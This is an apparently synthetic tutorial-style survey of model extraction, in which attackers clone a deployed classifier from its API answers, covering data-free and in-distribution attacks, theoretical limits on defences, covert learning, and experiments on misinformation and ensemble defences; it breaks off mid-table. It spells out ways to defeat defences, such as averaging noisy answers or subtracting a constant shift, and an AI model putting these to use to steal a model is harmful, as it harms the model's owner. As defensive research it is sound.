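# Defending deployed models against extraction when attackers' queries may or may not look like users' queries

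## How a deployed model is copied, and what a defence must achieve

Companies that train machine-learning models often keep them on their own servers and sell access. A customer sends inputs through a query interface (an API) and receives the model's answers, but never sees its training data or its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy from those answers alone by sending many inputs and training a new model on the pairs of inputs and answers. The deployed model is the *victim model* and the copy is the *clone*.

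*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) traces model extraction to a 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues, in which the attacker had the victim model label a dataset and then trained a clone on the labels. The usual motive is money, since a clone is worth having if it costs less than developing a model from scratch. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) calls this motive theft and describes a second, reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the clone as a stand-in for the victim model to prepare other attacks.

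### From queries to a clone

Take a service that names the breed of a dog from a photograph, the example with which Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, introduce the problem. Write $V$ for the victim model and $C$ for the clone. The attacker chooses photographs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, sends them, and collects the answers $y_i = V(x_i)$. Training then adjusts the clone's parameters $\theta$ until its answers to the same photographs come as close as possible to the ones collected:

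$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(C(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as two answers diverge. Training the copy to reduce this loss is ordinary supervised training with the victim model in place of a human labeller. It is also a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers distil their own models too, but an extraction attacker does it without the owner's permission. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, calls the result functionality stealing and distinguishes it from architecture stealing, in which the attacker infers the victim model's layers and settings.

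Attacks differ mainly in where the photographs come from. In *data-based* extraction, the attacker already has a set of photographs, which may or may not be of dogs, and queries the model with them. A careful attacker starts with those on which the current clone's predictions are least certain, so that the clone learns more from each query.

In *data-free* extraction the attacker has no photographs. Random pixels are a poor substitute. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Shafran and colleagues put the chance that a random input resembles the real data at 0.00001 per cent. The attacker therefore trains a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers into images. The generator makes a batch of images, the victim model labels them, and the clone trains to match the labels. The generator then trains to produce images that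 the clone and victim model still label differently, and the cycle repeats.

To train the generator, an attacker needs to know how the victim model's output would shift if an image changed slightly, but can't calculate this directly without the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that estimate the shift by changing the image slightly in several random directions, querying the model each time, and averaging the changes in output. This takes many queries. In the tests reported in *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a data-free attacker sent 2 million queries to copy a classifier of handwritten digits, 20 million for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

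How easily a model can be extracted also depends on the form of its answers. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class: 0.70 beagle, 0.25 basset hound, and 0.05 spread over the other breeds. A *hard label* gives only the top class, beagle. The soft label also shows that this dog lies fairly near the border with basset hounds, and a clone can learn from that. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) concludes that returning only hard labels increases the number of queries extraction needs but does not rule it out. Hiding the probabilities is therefore weak protection by itself. In the undefended baselines of Cheng and colleagues, the target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95 per cent accuracy. The soft-label attack produced a clone with 87 per cent accuracy, and a different attack that received only hard labels reached 85 per cent with 8 million queries.

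Language models can be copied in the same way, with prompts in place of photographs and text in place of labels. The text may include a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. The trace gives a student more to train on than the answer alone.

### Inputs like the users' and inputs unlike them

Users of the breed service upload pictures of dogs on sofas, in parks or half out of the frame. We call the distribution of these pictures $P$. An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the inputs that the developer built the victim model for and that its users send, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Cat photographs, chest X-rays and computer-generated noise are all OOD for the breed service. The service still returns a breed for them because it can only output breeds.

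The division differs from the one between data-based and data-free attacks, since a data-based attacker may send either dogs or cats. It is also not sharp, because wolves and drawings of dogs fall somewhere between, and Shafran and colleagues remark that the field uses both terms loosely. The 2022 paper *How to Steer Your Adversary* separates attackers by content, calling them "distribution-aware" if their queries share subject matter with the defender's training data and "knowledge-limited" if they do not.

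### Two goals in one objective

The defender wants ordinary users to go on receiving good answers, and wants any clone trained on those answers to be poor. Cheng and colleagues write both wishes as one objective. Let $D$ be the defended model, which the interface serves in place of the original $V$, and let $Q$ be the distribution from which the attacker draws queries. Their measure of agreement between two models on a distribution is

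$$U(A,B;P) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(A(x),B(x)\big),$$

where $K$ is the largest value that the loss can take. Agreement is 1 when the two models return identical answers and approaches 0 as they diverge. The defender then solves

$$\max_{D}\;\Big[\,U(V,D;P)\;-\;\lambda\,U(C_D,V;Q)\,\Big], \qquad C_D=\arg\min_{C}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathcal{L}\big(C(x),D(x)\big).$$

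The first term increases as the defended model behaves more like the original on users' photographs. The second subtracts the success of $C_D$, the best clone the attacker can train on the defended answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much harm to users the defender will accept for a given reduction in the clone's success.

Other works express the same goals with a limit rather than a weight. Kariyappa and Qureshi minimise the clone's accuracy subject to a floor on the accuracy that users receive. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) caps the average distortion of legitimate users' answers and maximises the clone's error within that cap. The choice between weight and limit changes little, but the distribution on which the clone is evaluated matters more. The objective above uses the attacker's distribution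 $Q$, whereas Kariyappa and Qureshi use the users' distribution $P$. Under the first standard, a clone that imitates the breed service perfectly on cats but fails on dogs would count as a success, even though no thief could sell it. Experiments mostly follow the second standard and test clones on ID data.

Suppose that the attacker sends exactly what users send, so that $Q=P$, and has enough queries and a large enough clone to reproduce the defended model on that distribution. Then $C_D$ and $D$ coincide there. If the loss is symmetric in its two arguments, the two terms of the objective are equal up to the factor $\lambda$, and the objective reduces to $(1-\lambda)\,U(V,D;P)$. The defender then does best to leave the model unchanged if $\lambda<1$ and to ruin it for everyone if $\lambda>1$. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) similarly calls stealing "generally inevitable" when the two distributions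 are close and the query budget suffices, because the victim model has to perform well for its users. A defence of this sort therefore has to rely on a difference between $Q$ and $P$ or on the attacker's shortage of queries.

### What the defender does not know

The defender cannot solve the objective directly because it depends on things the defender cannot observe. In Wang and Luan's threat model, the defender typically does not know the attack strategy, the clone's architecture, or whether a given query is benign or hostile. *Model-Guardian* (2025) adds the duration of the attack to these unknowns. The defender does know the original training data and the normal pattern of use, and controls every answer the interface returns.

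Researchers can partly cover the first two gaps by testing against several attacks and several clones. *D-ADD* (2025), for instance, gives the attacker's clone the same architecture as the victim model, which makes stealing easier and the test of the defence harder. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it, is a harder test still, and no set of existing attacks can replace this test. The third gap affects every answer. A defence that treats all queries alike cannot hinder the attacker without also hindering users.

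### The OOD assumption

Many defences close that third gap by assuming that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution and that the defender can therefore tell them from users' queries. This is the *OOD assumption*. If it holds, the trade-off in the objective almost disappears, since the defender can give the correct breed for dogs and nonsense for everything else.

Kariyappa and Qureshi stated an early and strong version of the assumption that attackers' queries are out-of-distribution (OOD). They considered a "data-limited" attacker, who lacks a large set of inputs representative of the training data, and wrote that all existing attacks invariably send OOD queries. Their evidence was an analysis of two attacks. In 2026, Wang and Luan still described the assumption as common.

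Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker lacks the training data. Providers keep it confidential to protect privacy and intellectual property, and the interface returns only answers, which don't show the attacker what the data looked like. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* adds that attackers can rarely get a dataset similar in meaning and statistics from the internet.

These reasons show only that the attacker lacks the training *set*, which is not enough to support the assumption, because an ID query only has to come from the same *distribution*. Even if the breed service keeps its photographs private, anyone with a phone can take more in a park. Cheng and colleagues raise the same doubt for large models, because developers train them on broad, public data and attackers may hold data just as broad and relevant to the task. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*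 lists further sources, including the attacker's own legitimate queries and compromised logs. An attacker who is also a paying customer already has ID inputs. The assumption is more plausible for, say, a classifier of scans from a rare disease, where a few hospitals hold nearly all the images.

Cost also pushes attackers towards ID data. Shafran and colleagues compared the costs for CIFAR-10, where commercial labelling of all 60,000 images costs about \$2,400 and collecting the images costs almost nothing. An attacker who needs 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each answer costs less than \$0.00012, whereas an attacker with 3,000 ID images, 5 per cent of the dataset, breaks even at \$0.80 an answer. Even a modest price per query therefore makes the data-free attack uneconomic while the attack with ID images still saves money. Attackers also want to avoid detection, which is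 why *How to Steer Your Adversary* assumes that they imitate benign queries.

The OOD assumption is an empirical claim about who attacks a particular service and with what data, so it can hold for one service and fail for another. Wang and Luan ask that defences keep working when attackers have ID queries.

### What a defence can change

A defender can adjust three things. One is *who receives an answer*. The provider can cap the number of queries per customer, watch for suspicious patterns, or demand a small computation before each answer, which adds little work for an ordinary user but a lot for someone sending many queries. These controls take few resources to run, but, as Zhao and colleagues note in their systematic survey, a heavy legitimate user and an attacker can look the same, and an attacker can spread queries over several accounts.

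A defence can also change *what the answer contains*. The interface can round the probabilities, return hard labels, or alter the probabilities so that a clone trained on them learns incorrectly. Researchers limit the alteration with a *perturbation budget*, the largest change that a defence may make to an answer's probabilities. They often measure the change by adding up the absolute differences over all classes. Cheng and colleagues allowed the perturbation defences they compared a total of 1.0. That is a generous budget, because it lets a defence turn 0.70 beagle and 0.25 basset hound into 0.20 and 0.75, which reverses the answer.

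The provider can also change *how the model is trained*, so that its ordinary answers are harder to learn from. The provider does this before deployment, so the interface needs no rule for judging individual queries.

All three kinds of defence can rely on the OOD assumption that attackers' queries look different from users'. A provider can refuse inputs that look unusual, return false answers to them, or train a model to behave misleadingly on them. Watermarks place a detectable signal in the answers or the model so that the owner can later show that a clone came from the model, but they do not prevent cloning.

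### How researchers score a defence

Four measures recur. *Victim accuracy* is the share of ID test inputs that the defended model classifies correctly, and *clone accuracy* is the share that the clone classifies correctly. *Agreement*, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the clone and the victim model give the same answer, right or wrong. The *query budget* is the number of queries the attacker may send.

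A copied model can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it. For example, two dog-breed classifiers that are each right on 90 per cent of photographs may disagree on as many as 20 per cent, if they make their mistakes on different photographs. An attacker who wants a working product needs the copy to be accurate, while one who wants it for reconnaissance needs it to match the original's answers, including the mistakes. Every figure should be reported with the query budget, because a defence that works against 100,000 queries may fail against 10 million.

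Defences with other aims are measured differently. Researchers judge a detector by how many attackers and how many honest users it flags, and a watermark by whether its signal survives in the clone. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, therefore scores each family of defences by its own measure and gives no overall score.

Researchers usually report victim accuracy and clone accuracy for defences that try to make the clone worse. The following figures are invented.

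| Invented example | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92% | 86% |
| Defence A | 91% | 71% |
| Defence B | 78% | 66% |

Defence B gives the lowest clone accuracy of the three options, but it lowers accuracy for users by 14 points, against 1 point for Defence A, and a service that returned breeds at random would reduce clone accuracy further than either. Victim accuracy is highest with no defence. The objective combines the two figures. With accuracy standing in for agreement, each row's score is its victim accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its clone accuracy. Defence A scores higher than no defence once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.07. Defence B scores higher than Defence A only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.6, but at such a weight the defender would score higher still by switching the service off, which brings both figures to zero, so no value of $\lambda$ makes Defence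 B the best choice.

Even the pair of accuracies depends on which attack was used in the test. Suppose Defence A returns wrong breeds for anything that does not look like a dog, and the 71 per cent was measured against an attacker who sent pictures of cats. An attacker who sends pictures of dogs gets the same correct answers as everyone else, so the clone's accuracy rises back towards 86 per cent while the victim's stays at 91 per cent.

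## Mathematical results on what a defence can and cannot guarantee

An attacker who sends dog photographs to the breed service gets the same answers as its users, and a short calculation shows how good a clone those answers allow. Suppose the defended model $D$ names the right breed on a share $a$ of users' photographs, and the clone disagrees with $D$ on a share $e$ of them. The clone is certainly right wherever $D$ is right and the clone agrees with it. This leaves out only the share $1-a$ on which $D$ is wrong and the share $e$ on which the two disagree, so

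$$\text{clone accuracy} \;\ge\; 1-(1-a)-e \;=\; a-e.$$

With $a=0.95$ and $e=0.05$, the clone is right on at least 90 per cent of users' photographs. To limit the clone's accuracy to 70 per cent without lowering $a$, a defender has to make it disagree with $D$ on at least a quarter of the photographs.

### Why in-distribution queries keep the disagreement small

When the attacker's queries are in-distribution (ID), a clone trained on enough of them disagrees with $D$ about as rarely on users' photographs as on the queries it was trained on.

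The defender can still choose which answers to get wrong. Suppose that $D$ errs on 5 per cent of photographs, and that the attacker's family of candidate models includes one that always names the right breed. That model disagrees with $D$ on exactly 5 per cent of photographs, whichever ones the defender chooses. An attacker who has enough ID queries and finds the best-fitting candidate therefore gets a clone with $e$ at or barely above 0.05, which is right about 90 per cent of the time or more. This holds as long as the answer to one query does not depend on the attacker's other queries.

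The argument leaves two possible obstacles to extraction. The first is that the attacker may have too few queries. *QUEEN* (2024), a defence covered later, comes with a bound of this kind, which relates the clone's error to the number of sensitive queries that the service answers honestly. The second is that finding the best fit may be computationally infeasible. Cryptographers build functions that anyone holding a key can compute exactly and that nobody else can learn from examples. To get this protection, a defender would have to make an accurate function hard to learn on the same inputs where it is accurate. A breed classifier is a poor candidate because its developer obtained it by learning from labelled dog photographs.

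Out-of-distribution (OOD) queries remove the difficulty, because false answers to them do not affect users. Suppose users send photographs of dogs and the attacker sends only cats. The clone may match $D$ on every cat and still disagree with it on most dogs. Since $e$ is a share of users' photographs, it may then be close to 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. But the defender must be able to recognise the cats. If the service mistakes 5 per cent of users' dogs for OOD queries and gives false answers to them, $a$ falls by up to 5 percentage points.

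### Why random wrong answers help little

Since the service can't tell an ID attacker from a user by the inputs, it might add random errors to everyone's answers. Take a task with two classes, terrier or not, and let the service flip 30 per cent of its answers, each independently of the others. An attacker collects answers to five similar photographs that share the same true answer and takes the majority. The majority is right with probability

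$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,5-j}\;\approx\;0.84.$$

A majority vote over 15 similar photographs is correct with probability about 0.95, while a user with one dog asks once and faces a 30 per cent chance of error. The clone can therefore become more accurate than the service it copies. The attacker does not need to take votes explicitly. A model that treats similar photographs alike cannot reproduce flipped answers scattered among them, so ordinary training pulls it towards the majority answer.

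Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, prove a general version for two-class models. Let $q$ be the number of queries that an attack of the attacker's own design needs when all answers are honest, and $\delta$ its probability of failure. Let the service answer wrongly with probability at most $\rho<\tfrac12$ on every input. An attacker who repeats each query and takes the majority then succeeds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ using

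$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. For $\rho=0.3$ the fraction equals 50.

Attacks designed for noisy answers do better than plain repetition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features in 900 queries, which cost \$0.09 at Amazon's price of \$0.0001 a query. When the service flipped 40 per cent of its answers, which would have made those answers wrong for users too, an algorithm built for noise needed 36,546 queries, or \$3.65.

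The same averaging occurs when the model returns a number rather than a class. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) studies this case under the assumption that attackers and users draw their queries from the same distribution, so its theory covers ID attackers. Let $U$ be the mean squared error that the defence adds to users' answers, $n$ the number of queries and $d$ the number of input features. The attacker predicts the value at a new input by averaging the answers at the nearest inputs already queried. For functions that do not change too steeply, and under independent noise, the clone's worst-case squared error is proportional to $(U/n)^{2/(d+2)}$. With two features and the noise in users' answers held fixed, a hundred times as many queries cut this error to a tenth. The error falls much more slowly with many features, but the attack on the 64-feature digit classifier shows that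 a simple model can be much easier to clone than the worst case.

### Where independence fails

A service can defeat repetition by storing its answers and returning the same one whenever a photograph is resubmitted. The attacker can then vary the photograph slightly, but this works only if the errors on similar photographs are independent. If the service calls every beagle a basset hound, 15 photographs of beagles all get the same wrong answer, and a majority vote doesn't correct it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that their proof fails if some inputs receive a wrong answer at least half the time. Such errors also affect users, since anyone who submits a photograph of a beagle gets the wrong breed.

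When there are many classes, even giving wrong answers most of the time may not hide the right one. Suppose a service that distinguishes ten breeds answers wrongly 60 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong breeds. It still returns the right breed 40 per cent of the time and each wrong breed less than 7 per cent of the time, so the right breed remains the most frequent answer.

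Wang and colleagues analyse the extreme case of dependence, in which the service shifts every numerical answer by the same amount. The clone learns the shift along with the function, so its error stays proportional to the users' loss, $U$, however many queries the attacker sends. They also prove that, against attackers who average over nearest neighbours, no defence with user loss $U$ can raise the clone's error above a fixed multiple of $U$. The defender can therefore make this kind of clone about as inaccurate as the service, but not much worse.

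A defender who knows the attacker's learning algorithm can sometimes do better. One of the attackers in *Model Privacy* fits a polynomial and chooses its degree with a standard statistical criterion. The defence against this attacker, Order Disguise, alters the answers so that too high a degree appears to fit best. The attacker then overfits, and the ratio of the clone's error to the users' loss can grow without limit as queries accumulate. However, the defence computes its alterations from the attacker's whole batch of queries, so a service that must answer each query on arrival cannot use it in this form. It also depends on the attacker using polynomial regression. For an unknown algorithm, Wang and colleagues analyse noise that is correlated between answers, with the correlation falling slowly as the answers get further apart in the query sequence. This slows the attacker's learning, but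 if the noise has a fixed size, the clone's worst-case error still goes to zero as queries accumulate.

They then tested defences on a language-model classifier that labels sentences from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or normal. The attacker sent 1,000 to 5,000 sentences, taken either from the model's training dataset or from a separate hate-speech dataset. With no defence, 1,000 queries from the training dataset produced a clone with 85 per cent accuracy. Copying the undefended model cost more with sentences from the other dataset. At an assumed price of one cent a query, the attacker reached 90 per cent of the original's performance for about \$10 with sentences from the training dataset and about \$50 with hate-speech sentences. Having the original's training data labelled would have cost more than \$1,000.

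Randomly shuffling the probabilities did little to hinder the attacker. Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation also had limited effect, especially when the queries were in-distribution or numerous. Misleading Shift worked much better. It pushes every answer towards whichever class is more common among the attacker's queries, and the resulting clone gave almost every sentence the same label.

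This result looks fragile against an adaptive attacker. With two classes, Misleading Shift adds the same constant to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) of every answer, so it does not change the order of the sentences from least to most toxic. An attacker with some hand-labelled sentences could estimate the constant and subtract it. An attacker who knew a few true values could do the same for the constant shift of numerical answers.

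### Extraction as active learning

How many queries an attacker needs depends on the kind of function and on how freely the attacker can choose inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues connect extraction to *active learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually to save the expense of human labellers. An extraction attacker also wants to use few labels, because each answer from the victim model costs money. Their central observation is that any algorithm that learns a class of functions from $q$ inputs of its own making is also an extraction attack with $q$ queries, so any advance in such algorithms is also an advance in extraction.

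An attacker who chooses queries carefully can need far fewer than one who sends random queries. Suppose a model answers "large breed" when a dog's weight exceeds a hidden threshold, and the attacker wants a clone that errs on at most one dog in a thousand. Querying random dogs takes on the order of 1,000 answers, while halving the remaining interval with each query takes about 10. In general, learning a linear classifier with $d$ features to error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random examples, whereas good active learners, which choose their queries, need roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A linear regression model can be recovered with exactly $d+1$ well-chosen queries, because each answer gives one equation in its $d+1$ unknown parameters. For models built from decision trees, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that provably reconstruct the whole prediction function,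 with bounds on the number of queries they need.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues mostly consider attackers who know nothing about the users' distribution and make up their inputs. The defender could in principle give false answers to such inputs. But ID attackers can also use active learning, by choosing their queries from a pool of unlabelled real inputs. For linear classifiers and well-behaved distributions such as the Gaussian, the number of queries again grows only as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An attacker can therefore stay in-distribution and keep most of the reduction in queries, at least for models this simple.

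Their claim that defence offers no "free lunch" comes from an experiment with a more carefully designed form of randomness. Alabdulmohsin and co-workers had designed the defence, which trains a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for each query. Its answers vary mainly near the boundary between the classes, where the classifiers disagree and active learners tend to concentrate their queries. The active attacks failed to recover the model, but a passive learner, which does not adapt its queries to earlier answers, succeeded. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that accuracy "might have to be sacrificed" to prevent extraction and left a full investigation to later work.

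That conclusion is a conjecture drawn from one defence for linear classifiers. The bound $a-e$ proves it in a limited setting, where the attacker has enough ID queries, a suitable family of models and the computing power to find the best fit. Much remains open outside this setting. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes the trade-off as a curve relating users' benefit to the attacker's, and lists theoretical bounds on the curve as future research.

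### Covert learning and defences that only observe queries

A provider may prefer to monitor queries without altering its answers. An attacker who repeatedly queries near a class boundary could stand out from ordinary customers. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) ask whether a learner can make useful queries to an unknown function while an observer who sees every query and answer gains nothing from them. Their main example is a biologist whose laboratory experiments are all public, but they also apply the idea to model extraction, where the attacker is the learner and the provider's monitoring system is the observer.

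A covert learning algorithm must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in a chosen class. There must also be an efficient program, the *simulator*, that produces imitation records of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real ones. The simulator is given random inputs with their answers, but it cannot query the function and is not given the learner's chosen class of hypotheses. If such a simulator exists, anything an efficient observer can learn from the real queries could also be learned from random examples.

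"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The guarantee therefore fails against an observer with unlimited computing power. It also rests on an unproven assumption, called *Learning Parity with Noise*, about *parity functions*. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of its input are 1. Given correct answers to random inputs, a learner can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations. If a share of the answers is flipped at random, no efficient method is known, and the assumption is that none exists. Cryptographers have built public-key encryption on this assumption.

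Canetti and Karchmer construct covert learners for a few classes of functions. For noisy parities they need a low-noise form of the assumption, in which the share of flipped answers is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for inputs of $n$ bits, or 1 per cent for 10,000 bits. They also cover decision trees of moderate size, and finding which parities over small sets of bits correlate strongly with an arbitrary function. For both, they assume that even algorithms that run much longer than efficient ones cannot solve parity with noise. In all these cases the random examples are strings of bits, all equally likely.

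The definition is nontrivial only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples and easier to learn from chosen ones. If random examples suffice, the attacker can send random inputs, and the observer sees only those. An ID attacker on the breed service can do this with dog photographs taken in a park, which need no disguise. Covert learning extends the problem for monitors to some functions that an attacker cannot learn from random examples. Karchmer applied it to extraction in a 2023 paper. According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-authored, covert learning algorithms can fool any polynomial-time detector that tries to stop model stealing by screening queries. If the hardness assumption is true, no efficient monitor can be proven to catch every extraction attack on the functions covered.

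The theorems do not cover neural networks. Canetti and Karchmer give no covert learner for them, and Anand and colleagues write that the field has seen little progress on new algorithms, perhaps because the definition is so demanding. The covert queries resemble uniformly random strings of bits, which hides them if users also send such strings. Among dog photographs they would look like noise, and a simple filter could pick them out. To extend the result to the breed service, someone would have to construct queries that pass for dog photographs but let the attacker learn more than ordinary dog photographs do.

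*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) relaxes the requirement by spreading the queries over several servers. It limits what the servers could learn by pooling their records only if at least one server's records are left out. The closest counterpart in extraction is an attacker with several accounts, and the protection would not apply if the provider combined the logs from all the accounts.

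The results also assume that the observer leaves the answers unchanged. For an intermediary who alters them, Canetti and Karchmer define a stronger, verifiable form of covert learning, in which the learner has some trustworthy examples of its own. With high probability, this learner either detects the interference and stops or ends with a good hypothesis. A provider who falsifies answers can therefore still deny such an attacker the model, but is unlikely to pass off a bad clone as a good one. Covert learning also does not hide the number of queries, which the simulator receives under the definition, so a provider can still count, charge for or cap them.

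## Experiments on defences that mislead attackers who send unusual inputs

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers built several defences that give misleading answers to out-of-distribution (OOD) queries, and tested them mostly on small photographs. A 2026 defence uses the same idea to protect models that classify molecules and other networks. The defences differ in how they detect unusual inputs and what they return for them. All of them normally return the model's unaltered answer, or something close to it, for in-distribution (ID) queries.

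### Adaptive Misinformation

Kariyappa and Qureshi based their defence on the top probability in the victim model's output. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded this probability for ordinary test images and for queries from two attacks. KnockoffNets takes its queries from another dataset, here CIFAR-100. Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts with a few in-distribution images and repeatedly alters them to increase the clone's loss. Most test images had high top probabilities, while the attacks' queries tended to have lower ones.

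The defence widens this gap during training. Besides the labelled images, the victim model $V$ trains on unrelated images, called outliers, for which the target answer $u$ gives every class the same probability:

$$\min_V\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x),y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(V(x'),u\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the outliers count in training. After this training, known as outlier exposure, a service that classifies 100 dog breeds should assign each breed a probability of about 1 per cent when it receives a picture of a kitchen. The developer must choose the outliers without knowing what attackers will send. For the CIFAR-10 model, Kariyappa and Qureshi used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as outliers.

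A second network, the misinformation model $W$, is trained on the same labelled images to make wrong predictions. Its loss is $-\log(1-W_y(x))$, where $W_y(x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. This loss is zero when the correct class gets no probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. For example, $W$ may predict any breed except beagle for a photo of a beagle.

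The interface returns a mixture of the two models' answers. If $p_{\max}$ is the top probability in $V(x)$, then

$$D(x)=(1-\alpha)\,V(x)+\alpha\,W(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\nu\,(p_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the top probability at which the two models count equally, and the steepness $\nu$ sets how abruptly the weight shifts from one to the other. With $\tau=0.8$ and $\nu=20$, a clear photograph of a beagle with a top probability of 0.98 gives $\alpha=1/(1+e^{3.6})\approx 0.03$, so the wrong model has about 3 per cent of the weight. A photograph of a cat with a top probability of 0.50 gives $\alpha=1/(1+e^{-6})$, so the wrong model has over 99 per cent. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000 in their experiments. With $\tau$ still at 0.8, $\alpha$ would then fall from almost 1 to almost 0 between top probabilities of 0.79 and 0.81, so the mixture practically switches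 from one model to the other.

An ID query therefore receives the victim model's real prediction if the model is confident. If it is not, as with a blurred photograph of a mixed-breed puppy, the user gets a false prediction. Raising $\tau$ gives false predictions for more of the attacker's queries and for more of these users' photographs. The model is often wrong about such photographs anyway, so accuracy falls by less than the share of photographs affected.

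The tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10, and photographs of 17 kinds of flower (Flowers-17). Without the defence, the victim models reached 99.4, 91.5, 93.6 and 98.2 per cent accuracy, respectively. The KnockoffNets attacker had 50,000 queries, and the JBDA attacker began with 150 in-distribution images. Both attackers gave the clone the same architecture as the victim model.

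On Flowers-17, the defence held the KnockoffNets clone to 14.3 per cent accuracy, but at a severe setting that lowered the defended model's accuracy by 7 points, to 91.1 per cent. Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that perturbs every answer, left the clone at 63.6 per cent for the same loss of accuracy. At settings that lowered the defended model's accuracy by less than half a point, Kariyappa and Qureshi reported reductions in clone accuracy of up to 40 per cent. Against JBDA, the defence's advantage over Prediction Poisoning was slight at some settings if the attacker trained on the top class alone.

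They attribute the difference to how much the false answers reveal. Perturbed answers stay correlated with the true ones, so a clone can still learn from them, while answers from a separate wrong model reveal much less. On MNIST and Flowers-17, clones of a model defended by Prediction Poisoning kept an accuracy near 50 per cent even when the perturbation was strong enough to reduce the defended model's own accuracy to zero.

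An ablation study, which removes one part of the defence at a time, supports this account. On MNIST, replacing $W$ with an untrained network made the trade-off worse. Replacing the switch with a fixed mixture for all queries did more damage, because users' accuracy dropped steeply while clone accuracy stayed high. Outlier exposure also protected the model by itself. On FashionMNIST, a clone of the model trained without it reached 65.9 per cent accuracy, while a clone of a model trained with it that returned no misinformation reached 39.5 per cent. The attacker learns little about the classes from a near-uniform answer. This benefit is also limited to OOD queries, because a model trained on outliers is still confident on ID images.

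Kariyappa and Qureshi discussed adaptive attackers but did not test their defence against them. An attacker could keep only the answers with a high top probability, which probably came from the honest model. They replied that few OOD queries would pass this filter, so the attacker would need many more queries, and that the provider could make the two models' confidence look alike. Doing so would make the probabilities less useful to customers who rely on them. They also conceded that their defence does not suit applications that use the probabilities in later calculations. Their reply assumes that the attacker has no reliable way to produce ID inputs, since an attacker with ID inputs would not need the filter.

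### An ensemble that agrees only on familiar inputs

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) describes a defence that gives inconsistent answers rather than deliberately false ones. It trains five models to classify ID images correctly but to disagree on an auxiliary set of OOD images. A fixed rule picks one of the five to answer each query. Two similar OOD images may therefore go to different models and get different labels, so the clone has to fit a function whose output changes abruptly.

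To measure whether two answers agree, the defence treats each list of probabilities as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them. Identical answers give 1. If one model returns 0.9 beagle and 0.1 basset hound and another returns the reverse, the cosine is $0.18/0.82\approx 0.22$. With answers $\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_5$ to an OOD image, training reduces

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big),$$

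a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine among all pairs. It adds this term, with a weight, to the usual classification loss on ID images.

The selection rule has to be secret and stable. If rotating an image slightly changed which model answered, an attacker could collect all five models' answers and average them. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore selected the model for each image using the output of a small network trained on an unrelated secret task, such as reading house numbers. Slight changes to an image rarely alter that output.

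An ID query receives an ordinary answer from one of the five models, and it matters little which one because all were trained to be accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for users fell from 94.8 to 94.4 per cent, and on the other four datasets it changed by less than 0.1 points. The next table gives clone accuracy for KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries and soft labels. In the last column, the attacker sends five randomly altered versions of each image and averages the answers, using five times as many queries.

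| Dataset | No defence | Diverse ensemble | Diverse ensemble, attacker averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
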